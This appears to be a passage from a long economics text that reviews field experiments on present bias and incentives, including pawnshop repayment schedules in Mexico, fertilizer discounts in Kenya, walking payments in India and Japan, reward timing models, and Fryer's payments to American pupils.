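A researcher who wants to know whether people who refuse a commitment would have gained from it has to impose it on some of them. DiTraglia and colleagues did this in a study of about 4,500 customers of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City. Pawnshop customers hand over valuables, usually gold, and borrow less than the valuables are worth. Under the usual contract, they could pay whenever they liked within three months, but if they didn't repay in full, they lost both the gold and any payments they had made. On average, borrowers thought they had a 92% chance of getting their gold back, yet 44% of loans ended in default.

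The researchers randomly divided borrowers into three groups. One had the usual contract. Another had to make three monthly payments, with a 2% fee on any late instalment. The lender collected this fee only from borrowers who eventually repaid the loan. The third group could choose between the two contracts, and 11% chose monthly payments.

Monthly payments cut borrowers' average financial costs by 19% and lowered the default rate by 7.7 percentage points. The third group makes it possible to estimate the effect on borrowers who would have refused them. Because assignment was random, about 11% of the compulsory group would have chosen monthly payments anyway. These people have the same contract in both groups, so any difference in average costs must come from the other 89%. Dividing that difference by 0.89 gives the average effect on people who would have refused, assuming that being offered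 a choice doesn't itself affect repayment. Monthly payments saved these borrowers an average of 192 pesos each, or 6.8% of the loan.

This is an average, and some borrowers could have lost money. The researchers used survey answers to estimate the effect on different kinds of borrowers, and found that only about 1% were likely to have paid more. That estimate could miss losses that the answers don't predict. A method that relies on fewer assumptions shows only that at least 28% of borrowers gained.

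Lower costs do not necessarily make borrowers better off, because flexibility has value too. But DiTraglia and colleagues calculate that impatience could justify refusing monthly payments only if borrowers discounted the future at more than 1,000%, and the result held after allowing for travel costs and the sentimental value of the gold. They suspect that overconfidence explains the refusals, since a borrower who is sure of repaying sees the late fee as a cost with no benefit. However, their measures of overconfidence and present bias did not predict who chose monthly payments.

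Lenders had little reason to correct the mistake, because they earned about 43% of the loan's value when a borrower defaulted and 22.5% when a borrower repaid on the last day. The researchers estimate that monthly payments would cut lenders' profit per borrower by 12 to 19%. Laibson's argument that institutions quietly impose the discipline people need works for a university, which benefits when its students finish their essays, but not for a pawnshop that earns more when its customers default.

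The Mexican result doesn't justify compulsion everywhere. The late fee was small, and borrowers who missed one payment could still catch up, whereas students in the library experiment lost $95 for missing a weekly target. Borrowers in other markets may also understand themselves better. DiTraglia and colleagues contrast their findings with a study by Allcott and colleagues of payday borrowers in the United States, who defaulted on only 3% of their loans. These borrowers predicted their future borrowing fairly accurately. They wanted an incentive to borrow less, but it helped them less than they expected.

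## Fertilizer discounts after the harvest in western Kenya

A payer can make an investment cheaper or easier instead of asking people to bind themselves to it. Economists tried this with maize farmers in Busia, a poor district of western Kenya. Shops there sold fertilizer in amounts as small as a kilogram, but only about a quarter of the farmers in one survey had used any in the past year. This low use would be underinvestment only if fertilizer was profitable on their farms, and the evidence for large gains came mostly from research stations.

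### Whether fertilizer paid

In *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008) tested this on farmers' own land over six growing seasons. Field workers from International Child Support (ICS), a Dutch charity, marked out adjacent plots of 30 square metres on each farm. One plot, picked at random, got top dressing (fertilizer applied when the maize is knee-high). In the first two trials, another plot got the full package recommended by the Ministry of Agriculture, which added hybrid seed and a second fertilizer at planting. On a comparison plot, farmers grew maize with their usual seed and no fertilizer. ICS paid for the supplies and weighed the harvests.

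| Treatment | Average rise in yield | Average return over the season (standard error) | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon of top dressing per planting hole | 28% | 5% (39) | −28% |
| ½ teaspoon | 48% | 36% (17) | 24% |
| 1 teaspoon | 63% | −11% (8) | −17% |
| Full official package | 91% | −39% (10) | −49% |

The officially recommended package produced the most maize but also the largest loss, because the extra maize was worth, on average, only 61% of what the package cost. Farmers were therefore right to ignore the recommendation.

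The case for underinvestment therefore rests on the half-teaspoon dose. Its 36% return is only about two standard errors from zero, and the researchers singled it out because it was the most profitable of the treatments they tried, which tends to exaggerate a result. The 36% figure also assumes that farmers kept the extra maize for months, until the price peaked. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011) uses the lower price just after harvest and allows for extra labour, which reduces the return to between 15% and 23% over about four months, or 52% to 85% a year.

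They put the gain for an average farm at $9.59 to $15.68 a season, on a harvest worth about $89. But they appear to have multiplied one season's fertilizer spending by an annual rate of return. At the seasonal rate, the gain is about $3 to $4.

Top dressing was thus a good but not spectacular investment. A farmer who spent 100 shillings got back 115 to 123, so someone with a delta of 1 would turn it down if their beta were below about 0.87 at the lower return or 0.81 at the higher one. Cheung and colleagues' estimate of beta for rewards other than money, 0.75, is below both thresholds.

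An investment with high average returns can also be unprofitable for some farmers. Suri (2011), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, argues that this explains why many Kenyan farmers don't plant hybrid maize, which they have to buy again every season. The 2009 working paper version, which uses a survey of about 1,200 households, describes three groups. A small group could have earned gross returns of about 150% but lived far from suppliers, so the seed was costly to obtain. A larger group had lower but still high returns and planted hybrid maize every season. A third group gained almost nothing from it and planted it in some seasons but not others.

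Suri's estimates concern seed, although about 80% of the farmers in the survey used hybrid seed and fertilizer together or used neither. For top dressing, Duflo and colleagues found little sign that returns varied predictably. Farmers' characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in returns, and among the 61 farmers who took part in two trials, a high return in one did not predict a high return in the other. But measurements from such small plots are noisy, so this test could have missed real differences.

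### Planning to buy and not buying

Almost 98% of farmers in the trials said they would use fertilizer the next season, but only 36% did. When asked why they didn't use it, the large majority of farmers said they had no money. Yet they had maize to sell right after the harvest, and those who did use fertilizer nearly always bought it months later, just before applying it.

Duflo and colleagues explain this with a model in which some farmers are patient in some periods and impatient in others. Buying fertilizer takes a small, fixed amount of effort to walk to town and decide what to buy. Suppose fertilizer costs 100 shillings, the trip and the decision feel like losing 5, and the extra maize will be worth 120. Money saved in the meantime earns 4. The farmer's delta is 1, and her beta is 0.9 when she is patient and 0.6 when she isn't. If she is patient at harvest time, she can compare three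 outcomes with spending the 100 shillings on herself immediately.

| Outcome | Value to a patient farmer at harvest |
|---|---|
| Buy fertilizer now | −105 + 0.9 × 120 = 3 |
| Save the money and buy later | −100 + 0.9 × (120 + 4 − 5) = 7.1 |
| Save the money, then spend it on something else | −100 + 0.9 × 104 = −6.4 |

If she thinks she has a 90% chance of staying patient, waiting looks best, worth about 5.8 on average compared with 3 for buying now. But if the real chance is 38%, waiting is worth about −1.3 on average. When she turns out to be impatient, buying is worth −105 + 0.6 × 120 = −33, so she spends her savings on something else.

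A 3-shilling discount at harvest would be enough to make her buy immediately. If she is impatient later in the season, an unexpected discount would have to exceed 33 shillings to persuade her. The late discount is a corrective payment, so it has to offset her impatience. At harvest she already intends to spend the 100 shillings, so the early discount only has to make up for the trip and the earnings she gives up on her savings. The early discount does not help farmers who are impatient at harvest.

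### The SAFI programme

ICS and the researchers tested this with the Savings and Fertilizer Initiative (SAFI). A field officer visited farmers just after the harvest and offered to sell them fertilizer at the normal price with free delivery. Farmers had to decide during the visit and could pay in cash or maize. Free delivery saved them a walk of about half an hour, and that time was worth a little under 5% of the price of the average purchase.

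The first round followed the harvest at the end of 2003. The next season, 45% of the farmers who received the offer used fertilizer, compared with 34% of the whole comparison group, an increase of about a third. Duflo and colleagues report a rise of 47% to 70% across both rounds, but they measure it against farmers who took part in no trial that season, about a quarter of whom used fertilizer.

In the second round, the researchers randomly assigned farmers to a comparison group or to one of four offers. One group got the same offer as before. A second group met the field officer before the harvest and chose when the officer should return to sell them fertilizer with free delivery. The other two groups got offers two to four months after the harvest, around the time for top dressing. One got free delivery at full price, and the other got free delivery and a 50% discount.

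| Offer | Bought through the programme | Used fertilizer that season | Estimated effect on use, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28% | |
| Free delivery just after harvest | 39% | 38% | 17 to 18 |
| Free delivery at a time the farmer chose before harvest | 41% | 47% | 21 to 22 |
| Free delivery late in the season | 20% | 33% | 10 (not significant) |
| Free delivery and half price late in the season | 46% | 41% | 13 to 14 |

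The estimated effects are larger than the raw gaps because they adjust for differences between the groups. Before the programme, 53% of farmers in the comparison group had ever used fertilizer, compared with 37% to 45% in the other groups.

Free delivery just after the harvest raised fertilizer use at least as much as a 50% discount later. The evidence that it worked better than late free delivery is weaker, since the difference was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). The late offers were also at a disadvantage because many farmers had already planted and could use fertilizer only as top dressing that season.

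Among farmers who could choose the timing, 44% asked for a visit right after the harvest and 52% for a later one. Farmers who trusted themselves to save had a reason to wait, since their money could earn something in the meantime. The early choices suggest that many farmers wanted help committing to the purchase. This evidence is only moderately strong, because waiting would have earned very little on a purchase averaging less than $2, and some farmers may have just wanted to get the purchase over with.

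Earlier pilots give stronger evidence that the timing of payment mattered. Between 60% and 70% of farmers ordered fertilizer on the day of the offer, however long they had to pay. But 64% bought it when they had to pay immediately, compared with 30% when the officer returned for the money a few days later and 17% when the officer returned after a few months. These pilots took place in different villages and seasons, but purchases also fell, from 47% to 29% to none, in a small test of all three versions with 52 farmers in the same schools.

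In the season after each round, farmers who had received the post-harvest offer were no longer more likely to use fertilizer than the comparison group. The model predicts this because the offer changes only the timing of a farmer's purchase, so at the next harvest she faces the same choice and makes the same mistake.

### Other explanations for the result

Saving farmers a walk cannot explain much of the effect by itself, because free delivery later in the season saved the same walk and had a smaller effect. The early offer also doesn't seem to have worked by reaching farmers when they felt rich. Farmers who chose the date of their offer before the harvest, during what Kenyans call the hungry season, bought as often as those who got the offer on the spot.

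To test whether farmers had forgotten to buy fertilizer while they still had money, field officers visited 88 farmers after a later harvest, reminded them that nearby shops sold fertilizer in small amounts, and urged them to buy early if they tended to put it off. The reminder had no detectable effect compared with 107 farmers who didn't get it, but the test was too small to rule out an effect as large as SAFI's. The share of farmers who had bought top dressing or planned to was an estimated 2 to 3 percentage points higher with the reminder, with a margin of error of about 14 points or more.

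A lack of safe ways to save is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A farmer with cash at home might lose it to theft, a relative in need or an illness, and buying fertilizer early would protect the money. To test whether farmers were using SAFI for this, field officers offered some of them a good price for their maize just before making the fertilizer offer. About half sold some, which left them with cash that was easier to lose than maize. They were hardly more likely to buy fertilizer (41%, compared with 38%).

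However, this test only shows that farmers weren't especially worried about cash, since they might have found maize and cash equally hard to keep. The pilots don't separate impatience from a lack of money either, because a farmer who ordered fertilizer and couldn't pay three months later might have given in to temptation or paid a hospital bill. Telling the two apart takes experiments that supply cash or credit when people need to invest. The distinction matters less for raising fertilizer use, since an early sale helps in either case.

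### A small discount compared with a heavy subsidy

Some African governments have subsidized fertilizer heavily, such as Malawi, which paid two thirds of the price. Duflo and colleagues used their model to compare such a subsidy with a small discount at harvest. They first estimated the shares of farmers who were always patient (*a*) and sometimes patient (*s*), the latter with a probability *p* of being patient in any period. The rest were always impatient.

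Without SAFI, a sometimes-patient farmer uses fertilizer only if she is patient both at harvest and when it is time to apply it. With SAFI, she needs to be patient only at harvest. The shares of farmers using fertilizer without SAFI, with SAFI, and in all three seasons without SAFI give three equations:

$$a + s\,p^2 = 0.24, \qquad a + s\,p = 0.40, \qquad a + s\,p^6 = 0.14$$

Solving the equations gives 14% of farmers who were always patient, 69% who were sometimes patient and 17% who were always impatient, with *p* about 0.38. With three equations and three unknowns, the model automatically fits the figures used to solve it. It also predicts that 60% of the comparison group would never use fertilizer over the three seasons, and 57% never did. But it predicts that only 35% of the farmers who chose their own timing would use fertilizer, and 47% did.

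The researchers then added up the gains and losses from each policy, compared with doing nothing. A value of 1 equals the cost of fertilizing one farmer's field with the half-teaspoon dose.

| | Two-thirds subsidy | Small discount at harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Economic cost of raising the tax money | −0.166 | −0.008 |
| Waste from using a second dose | −0.126 | 0 |
| Gain from farmers who start using fertilizer | 0.114 to 0.173 | 0.024 to 0.037 |
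| Total | −0.178 to −0.119 | 0.016 to 0.029 |

The subsidy reaches every farmer, but it makes fertilizer so cheap that patient farmers double their dose, and the second half-teaspoon is worth less than it costs to supply. The discount reaches fewer farmers but wastes almost nothing.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that patient farmers would double their dose, which the experiment barely tested. Fertilizer users who got the 50% discount used about 40% more fertilizer than other users, but the difference was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that a government could limit how much subsidized fertilizer each farmer buys. If every farmer got exactly one dose, raising the tax money would cost 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.13, and no fertilizer would be wasted. The subsidy's total would then be between −0.02 and 0.04. At the higher estimate of fertilizer's return,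 the subsidy would do better than the small discount.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of sending staff to farms. Farmers who bought through SAFI spent $1.92 on average, enough to top-dress about a tenth of an acre. A return of 15% to 23% on that is 30 to 45 cents. The researchers concede that the programme cost too much to adopt as policy. In a 2009 pilot, they instead handed out coupons at schools and churches for 15% off up to 25 kilograms of fertilizer, valid until shortly after the harvest. Of the 329 people who got a coupon, 30% bought fertilizer, and the subsidy cost about $1 per farmer. The pilot did not measure how many of them would have bought it anyway.

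### A subsidy in Mozambique with lasting effects

A temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect if it teaches people something. *Subsidies and the African Green Revolution* (Carter, Laajaj and Yang, 2021) reports the first randomized trial of a government-run subsidy for farm supplies in Africa. Maize farmers in Mozambique received a one-time voucher for improved seed and fertilizer. They used more of both and their yields rose, and these effects persisted in later years without a subsidy.

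Farmers with subsidized friends or relatives also used more of the new supplies, harvested more maize, and came to expect higher returns from the supplies. These spillovers accounted for most of the subsidy's total gains, so comparing voucher holders only with their neighbours would have missed much of the benefit. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsidy worked by giving farmers information they had lacked.

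In Busia, by contrast, farmers had long known about fertilizer, and most already said they planned to use it. SAFI's post-harvest offer gave them no new information and didn't change the choice they faced the next season. Farmers could still have learned which dose to use, since only one of the four treatments in the 2008 trials was clearly profitable, but SAFI didn't teach them that.

Information may not fully explain the difference between the two countries. The Mozambican vouchers covered seed as well as fertilizer, and larger harvests may have given farmers money to buy supplies the following year. *Savings, Subsidies, and Technology Adoption* (Carter, Laajaj and Yang, 2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers on the Mozambican experiment, points out that better ways to save could raise or lower fertilizer use, because farmers could set money aside for next season's fertilizer or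 build up savings instead of buying it.

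## Paying people with diabetes in India to walk: how much to pay and when

A Kenyan farmer who had just sold her maize needed only a small discount to buy fertilizer, because she already meant to set money aside for it. Exercise is harder to encourage, because someone with diabetes has to walk every day for the sake of better health years from now. Anyone who pays people to walk to make up for present bias has to decide how much to pay for each day's walking and when to pay it.

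### How large the payment should be

Suppose an investment costs a person *c* today and brings a benefit *b* later. If delta is 1 and a payer adds an immediate payment *s*, the person invests when

$$c \le \beta b + s$$

Investing is the right choice whenever *c* is at most *b*. The two conditions coincide when

$$s = (1-\beta)\,b$$

For the student whose revision brings a later benefit of 15, with a beta of 0.6, the corrective payment is 6. On a day when revising costs her 10, a payment slightly above 1 would be enough, but the payer would need to know that day's cost. With a payment of 6, she revises whenever the cost is below 15 and skips it when the cost is higher, so the payer doesn't need to know the cost.

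The payer has to know beta and the benefit. The numbers below are only an illustration and compare the student with someone whose beta is 0 and who therefore ignores the later benefit.

| | Beta of 0.6 | Beta of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost accepted without payment | 9 | 0 |
| Corrective payment | 6 | 15 |
| Highest cost accepted with that payment | 15 | 15 |
| Payment if the payer wrongly thinks the benefit is 20 | 8 | 20 |
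| Highest cost accepted with the wrong payment | 17 | 20 |

The payer overestimates the benefit by 5 in both cases. The student still gives her own, correct estimate a weight of 0.6, so she accepts costs up to 2 too high. The other person has no estimate of their own, so they may accept costs up to 5 too high. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture made this kind of error when it recommended a fertilizer package that lost farmers money. Mistakes about beta matter too. A payer who thinks the student's beta is 0.75 will pay 3.75, and she will then turn down revision that costs more than 12.75.

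The formula also assumes that the student values the payment in full on the day she revises. If she discounted a later payment as heavily as she discounts the benefit of revising, the payer would have to promise 10 to match the effect of paying 6 now. The meta-analyses estimate beta for money at 0.94 to 0.98, so a delayed payment would have to be only slightly larger.

A program often has to pay everyone the same rate. Suppose half the students have a beta of 0.6 and should get 6, and the other half have a beta of 1 and should get nothing. If the payment changes the decisions of equal numbers from each half, the best single rate is 3. If nearly all the patient students would revise anyway, the best rate is close to 6, because the payment changes almost only the impatient students' decisions. In work on subsidies for energy-saving light bulbs, the economists Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky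 derived the general rule that the rate should match the average bias of the people whose decisions it changes, which can differ a lot from the average bias of everyone who receives it.

### Twenty rupees for 10,000 steps

Few programmes set their payments this way, because nobody knows the benefit of a walk to within a few rupees. *Designing Incentives for Impatient People* (Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2024) instead compared how much walking several payment schemes produced and at what cost. The trial recruited 3,192 people aged 30 to 65 with diabetes or high blood sugar in the city of Coimbatore, Tamil Nadu. Participants walked about 7,000 steps a day before it began.

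The researchers gave most of them a pedometer and a target of 10,000 steps a day for 12 weeks. In the standard contract, participants earned 20 rupees (about $0.30) in mobile phone credit for each day they met the target, paid weekly. They reported their steps every evening to an automated phone line, and staff checked the reports against the pedometers every two to three weeks. A monitoring group got a pedometer and the same target without payment, and a control group got neither.

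| Contract | People | Rise in days on target, in percentage points | Share of days on target that earned money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees a day, paid weekly | 902 | 21.1 | 100% |
| 20 rupees a day, paid daily | 166 | 20.1 | 100% |
| 20 rupees a day, paid every four weeks | 164 | 17.7 | 100% |
| 20 rupees a day, but only in weeks with at least four or five days on target | 1,106 | 19.8 | 89% |
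| 10 rupees a day, paid weekly | 66 | 13.7 | 100% |

These increases are relative to the monitoring group, whose members reached the target on 29% of days. Across all the contracts, payment added 1,266 steps a day, or about 13 minutes of brisk walking. Participants could have cheated by lending the pedometer to someone more active, but in 835 unannounced home visits the researchers almost never found anyone doing so.

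Under the standard contract, people reached the target on about half of all days, and they would have reached it on more than half of those days without being paid. Each additional day on target therefore cost about 48 rupees. Halving the payment cut this to about 31 rupees but reduced the extra walking by about a third. That comparison rests on only 66 people, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger.

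The gains in health were modest. People offered payment had random blood sugar (a single reading at any time of day) about 6 milligrams per decilitre lower than the control group, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Among people who started with above-median blood sugar, the difference was about 13 milligrams per decilitre, significant at the 5% level. The researchers' preregistered measure, a longer-term indicator called HbA1c, hardly changed. They blame a heat-sensitive testing device, which is plausible, but the evidence for a health benefit still rests mostly on random blood sugar. Some of the extra walking continued after the payments stopped.

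Paying more often made no detectable difference. The daily and monthly groups were too small for this to be conclusive, so Aggarwal and colleagues also checked whether people walked more as payday approached, as they would if they discounted the money heavily. They didn't, and this test was precise enough to rule out even small effects. Participants received phone credit and had typical urban incomes, so payment frequency might matter more to people who need the money for food that day.

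### Paying only for several days together

The contract that required people to meet their target on four or five days produced about as much walking as the standard one and cost 10 to 15% less. The researchers had expected it to suit people who are impatient about effort, meaning those who see tomorrow's effort as much lighter than today's.

In their example, a worker has to work on two days. She values the effort of a day's work at $10, but on the first day she counts the second day's effort at half. If the payer rewards each day separately, it has to pay $10 a day, or $20 in total, because she counts each day's effort in full when that day comes. It can pay less by offering one sum after the second day, on the condition that she works both days. On the first morning, she counts that day's effort as $10 and the next day's as $5, so a promise of slightly more than $15 is enough. On the second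 day, she counts the effort as $10 again, but she still works because the whole payment depends on it.

A naive person responds in the same way, because the response depends only on the second day's effort seeming small on the first morning. She doesn't have to recognize that she has a problem or sign up for a restriction, both of which a commitment device requires.

To test this explanation, Aggarwal and colleagues measured people's impatience by their agreement with statements such as "I'm continually saying 'I'll do it tomorrow'." Compared with the standard contract, bundled pay raised the share of days on target by 2 to 3 percentage points among people with above-median impatience and lowered it by 3 to 4 points among the rest, a difference of about 6 points.

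This supports the theory but does not prove it. The researchers had planned to use a version of the convex time budget, but many participants did not understand it, so they added the questionnaire partway through and have answers from only the last 55% of the sample. Using earlier survey answers to predict everyone's score gave a similar result. Two other measures of impatience gave results in the same direction, one of them significant only at the 10% level. Impatient people may also differ from patient ones in ways the researchers didn't measure, although the result held when they accounted for income, health and previous walking.

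Bundled pay saves money partly by leaving some effort unpaid. Someone with a five-day threshold who reaches the target on four days and then falls ill earns nothing that week. She loses at most 80 rupees and can start again the next week. At the end of the trial, people on bundled contracts were as interested in continuing as people on the other contracts. Before the trial, when the researchers offered a choice, about half preferred a bundled contract to the standard one, although it could never pay them more.

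### When the payer cannot see who needs which target

If the target is 10,000 steps a day, someone who normally walks 4,000 may give up, and someone who normally walks 11,000 will collect the money without walking more. The payer would like to give them different targets, but if every target earns the same reward, everyone has a reason to claim to walk less than they do.

Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, tested a solution that economists had worked out decades earlier for firms selling to customers with different budgets. The payer offers a menu of step targets, with more pay for higher targets, and sets the amounts so that people choose the target meant for them. As an invented example, suppose a light walker would need at least 6 rupees to make 8,000 steps worth the effort, and at least 25 for 12,000. A heavy walker reaches 8,000 anyway and would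 need at least 3 to go on to 12,000.

| | Light walker's gain | Heavy walker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 steps for 20 rupees | 14 | 20 |
| 12,000 steps for 20 rupees | −5 | 17 |
| 8,000 steps for 10 rupees | 4 | 10 |
| 12,000 steps for 20 rupees | −5 | 17 |

When both targets pay 20 rupees, both people choose 8,000 steps, and the heavy walker does nothing extra. When the lower target pays 10, the light walker still chooses it, and the heavy walker chooses 12,000. The payer also spends 30 rupees a day instead of 40.

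The trial ran in Coimbatore from 2019 to 2021 with 6,882 adults who had diabetes or high blood pressure, according to *Exercise Incentives to Encourage Adults to Walk More in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. The researchers randomly assigned some people to choose from a menu and others to one of three fixed targets. Another group got only a pedometer.

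The middle fixed target, the benchmark the researchers had chosen in advance, raised walking by about five minutes a day. The menu added roughly four minutes, making the effect 80% larger without raising the amount paid out. People chose targets much as the theory predicts. Among the tenth of people who had walked least beforehand, only 10% chose the highest target, compared with more than 60% among the tenth who had walked most.

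The 80% is a large improvement on a small effect, since even with the menu, people gained fewer minutes than participants in the earlier trial. Dizon-Ross and Zucker could not measure health in this trial. They assume that extra steps do as much good for heavy walkers as for light ones, an assumption that the earlier trial and some medical studies support. If light walkers benefited more, a payer might prefer to spend the money on them.

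Age, sex and health measurements predicted walking so poorly that assigning people targets based on them did much worse than offering the menu. Targets chosen by a machine-learning model did about as well as the menu, but the model needed a record of how much each person already walked, which a health service would rarely have. People could also get an easier target by walking less while the service measured them. The researchers saw little of this but caution that it might become more common in a permanent programme.

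Choice can also backfire. Dizon-Ross and Zucker describe an experiment by Woerner and colleagues that let students choose between being paid for each meditation session and being paid only for sessions on three consecutive days. Letting students choose lowered performance, perhaps because the schemes were hard to compare. A menu works if people can tell which option suits them and if that is the option the payer wants them to take. People's choices also reveal how burdensome they find walking, which is different from how much they neglect their future health.

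### Cash or charity in Japan

In the corrective formula, *s* is what the payment is worth to the person who receives it, which may be less than what the payer spends. Many Japanese employers and local governments reward exercise with donations to charity. In *Scaling Charitable Incentives* by Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025), a quarter of the local governments surveyed had run sports events with charitable rewards, and 45% had run them with financial rewards.

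Sasaki and colleagues recruited 808 smartphone users around Tokyo and Osaka and recorded their steps through an app for a week in February 2024. They randomly assigned people to a control group, cash rewards, charitable donations, or a choice between cash and donations. Cash added about 1,000 steps a day. Donations had no significant effect, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

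The researchers then surveyed 1,200 local government officials and 1,200 private-sector employees who might plan such programmes. Both groups greatly overestimated how much donations would increase walking, and also overestimated their effect on participation and generosity. A planner who relied on these predictions could easily scale up the wrong incentive.

Organizations choose donations only partly because of mistaken predictions. In another part of the survey, respondents chose between hypothetical programmes that differed in several ways at once, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Respondents cared about steps, but also about participation, health, generosity and their organization's reputation. Donations tended to improve people's opinion of the organization that offered them, so an employer that wants goodwill as well as exercise might choose donations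 knowing that they produce fewer steps.

The trial lasted only a week, too short to show whether the effect of cash would fade or that of donations would grow. The size of the reward may also matter. Sasaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas in which people worked harder for charity than for themselves when the rewards were small, but not when they were larger.

### Where to place rewards in a long task

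Writing a thesis takes months, whereas walking 10,000 steps takes a day, so a payer has to decide whether to reward the finished thesis or the chapters along the way. In 2014, Kleinberg and Oren proposed an influential model that represents such a task as points joined by one-way arrows. Each point is a stage of the work, each arrow is a step that takes some effort, and the reward comes at the end. At every point, a naive person with present bias exaggerates the effort of the next step, chooses the route that seems best, takes one step and then calculates again. She may therefore drift onto a route she would never have planned, or give up halfway even though the effort required and the reward have not changed.

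A payer can keep someone going with rewards at points along the way, but later researchers proved that finding the best points is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima (2024), in *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias*, made the problem manageable by studying only tasks in which a person builds up progress towards a goal, such as 30 hours of exercise in a month. They also assumed that a day's discomfort rises faster than the work done that day.

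Suppose a student with a beta of 0.5, who counts future costs and rewards at half their value, has two days to do six hours of work. Each day's discomfort equals the square of the hours she works that day, and she receives a reward of 28 on a later day if she finishes. On the first day, she plans to work two hours now, at a discomfort of 4, and four hours tomorrow, at a discomfort of 16 that she counts as 8. The total of 12 is less than the reward, which she counts as 14, so she starts. On the second day, the four hours count as the full 16 and the reward still counts as 14, so she stops and earns nothing for her two hours of work. The payer would have had to offer at least 32 to get her to finish.

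Akagi and colleagues call a reward like the 28 exploitative because the person works for it but never collects it. Over longer periods, such rewards can get more total progress from strongly present-biased people than any goal they would reach.

Whether to split the reward depends on how strong the student's present bias is. The next table uses the same model for a payer who has 32 to spend over two days and sets only goals that the student will meet.

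| Beta | Hours of work for one reward of 32 at the end | Hours of work for a reward of 16 each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

If the only reward comes at the end, a student with a beta of 0.3 leaves about three quarters of the work until the second day. That much work is so unpleasant that she will finish only if the goal is low. Daily rewards make her spread the work out. A student with a higher beta spreads it fairly well without them, and a single reward at the end gets slightly more work out of her than daily rewards do.

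This seems to conflict with the Indian trial, where paying for several days together worked better for impatient people, but the tasks differ. The student can leave most of her hours until the last day, while a walker who misses Monday's target cannot make up for it with 20,000 steps on Tuesday, because Tuesday still counts as one day. Bundled pay therefore takes advantage of future effort seeming easier, without letting people put it all off until the last day.

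*Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) extends the model to people whose delta is below 1. A low delta alone never makes someone abandon a task, but it makes a present-biased person more likely to do so. The best reward schedule also varies greatly across the range of deltas that studies of people usually find, so a payer would need good estimates of both delta and present bias.

Akagi and Kurashima found that exploitative rewards are most effective on people with a low beta and a high delta. They object to these rewards because repeated failure can damage people's confidence, unpaid work can destroy their trust in the payer, and the losses fall mainly on those with the strongest present bias. Both papers derive their results mathematically and assume that people are naive. A sophisticated student offered the reward of 28 would foresee that she would stop on the second day if she left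 four hours of work for it. She could instead work two and a half hours on the first day, leaving little enough for the second that she would finish and collect the reward.

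## Paying pupils for reading books or for grades

The Coimbatore program aimed to improve walkers' health, but it paid them for steps rather than for lower blood sugar. A school that wants its pupils to learn more faces a similar choice between input payments, for activities such as reading, and output payments, for results such as test scores.

The standard economic argument favours paying for outputs, such as grades, over inputs, such as reading books. A pupil who earns money for a higher score can get it by reading, practising sums or asking a teacher for help, and she presumably knows better than the school which of these works for her. Paying for an input steers her towards the activity the school has picked. But the argument depends on pupils knowing how to turn effort into scores, being able to make themselves work weeks before the reward arrives, and receiving scores that reliably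 reflect their work.

### Payments in four cities

The economist Roland Fryer tested paying pupils for reading books and for grades in low-scoring American school districts between 2007 and 2009. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2010) describes the experiments in 261 schools in Dallas, Washington, New York and Chicago. The schools volunteered, and his team randomly chose which would pay their pupils.

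Dallas and Washington paid for inputs. In Dallas, second graders (aged seven or eight) earned $2 for each book they read, up to 20 books a semester, if they scored at least 80% on a computer quiz about the book on their only try. Washington paid pupils in grades six to eight for attendance, good behaviour and three other things that each school chose, typically wearing a uniform, homework and classwork. It paid $2 a day for each of the five, so a perfect fortnight earned $100.

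New York and Chicago paid for outputs. In New York, fourth graders took ten interim tests during the year. They earned $5 for finishing each one, and the payment rose steadily with their score to $25 for perfect marks. Seventh graders earned twice as much. Chicago paid ninth graders every five weeks for their grades in five subjects, with $50 for an A, $35 for a B, $20 for a C and nothing for a D. A pupil who failed one subject lost the money for all five until she made up the course. Pupils got half their earnings straight away and the rest only if they finished high school.

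Fryer judged the payments mainly by separate achievement tests that pupils were not paid for. He reports the effects in standard deviations. One standard deviation is the gap between a pupil in the middle of the class and one at the 84th percentile. Allan and Fryer (2011), in *The Power and Pitfalls of Education Incentives*, count 0.08 standard deviations as about a month of schooling. Standard errors are in brackets.

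| City and grade | Average earned | Effect on reading | Effect on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, grade 2 | $14 | 0.012 (0.069) | 0.079 (0.086) |
| Washington, grades 6 to 8 | $533 | 0.152 (0.092) | 0.114 (0.106) |
| New York, grade 4 | $139 | −0.026 (0.034) | 0.062 (0.047) |
| New York, grade 7 | $232 | 0.004 (0.017) | −0.031 (0.037) |
| Chicago, grade 9 | $696 | −0.006 (0.028) | −0.010 (0.023) |

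None of these effects is significant at the 5% level.

### How the headline changed

The 2010 working paper nevertheless concluded that paying for inputs raises achievement and paying for outputs does not. The published article, Fryer's *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011), concluded that the effect on test scores was statistically zero in each city. The change in conclusion came from the estimates for Dallas and Washington, since those for New York and Chicago hardly differed between the two versions.

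Dallas pupils in ordinary classes took a test in English, and those in bilingual classes took a different one in Spanish. In 2010, Fryer analysed the two groups separately because he thought their score distributions were too different to combine. The payments raised reading comprehension by 0.18 standard deviations among pupils who took the English test and lowered it by about as much among those who took the Spanish test. The main analysis in 2011 combined the groups, and the effects cancelled out. The 2011 article still reports a statistically significant gain in reading of 0.173 (0.069) for pupils who took the English test, and its abstract singles out English-speaking pupils in Dallas as the exception.

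A school district deciding whether to pay all of its second graders needs to know the combined effect. But the separate subgroup results are more informative about whether paying for books can work, and Fryer found that the gain held up after correcting for the number of subgroups examined.

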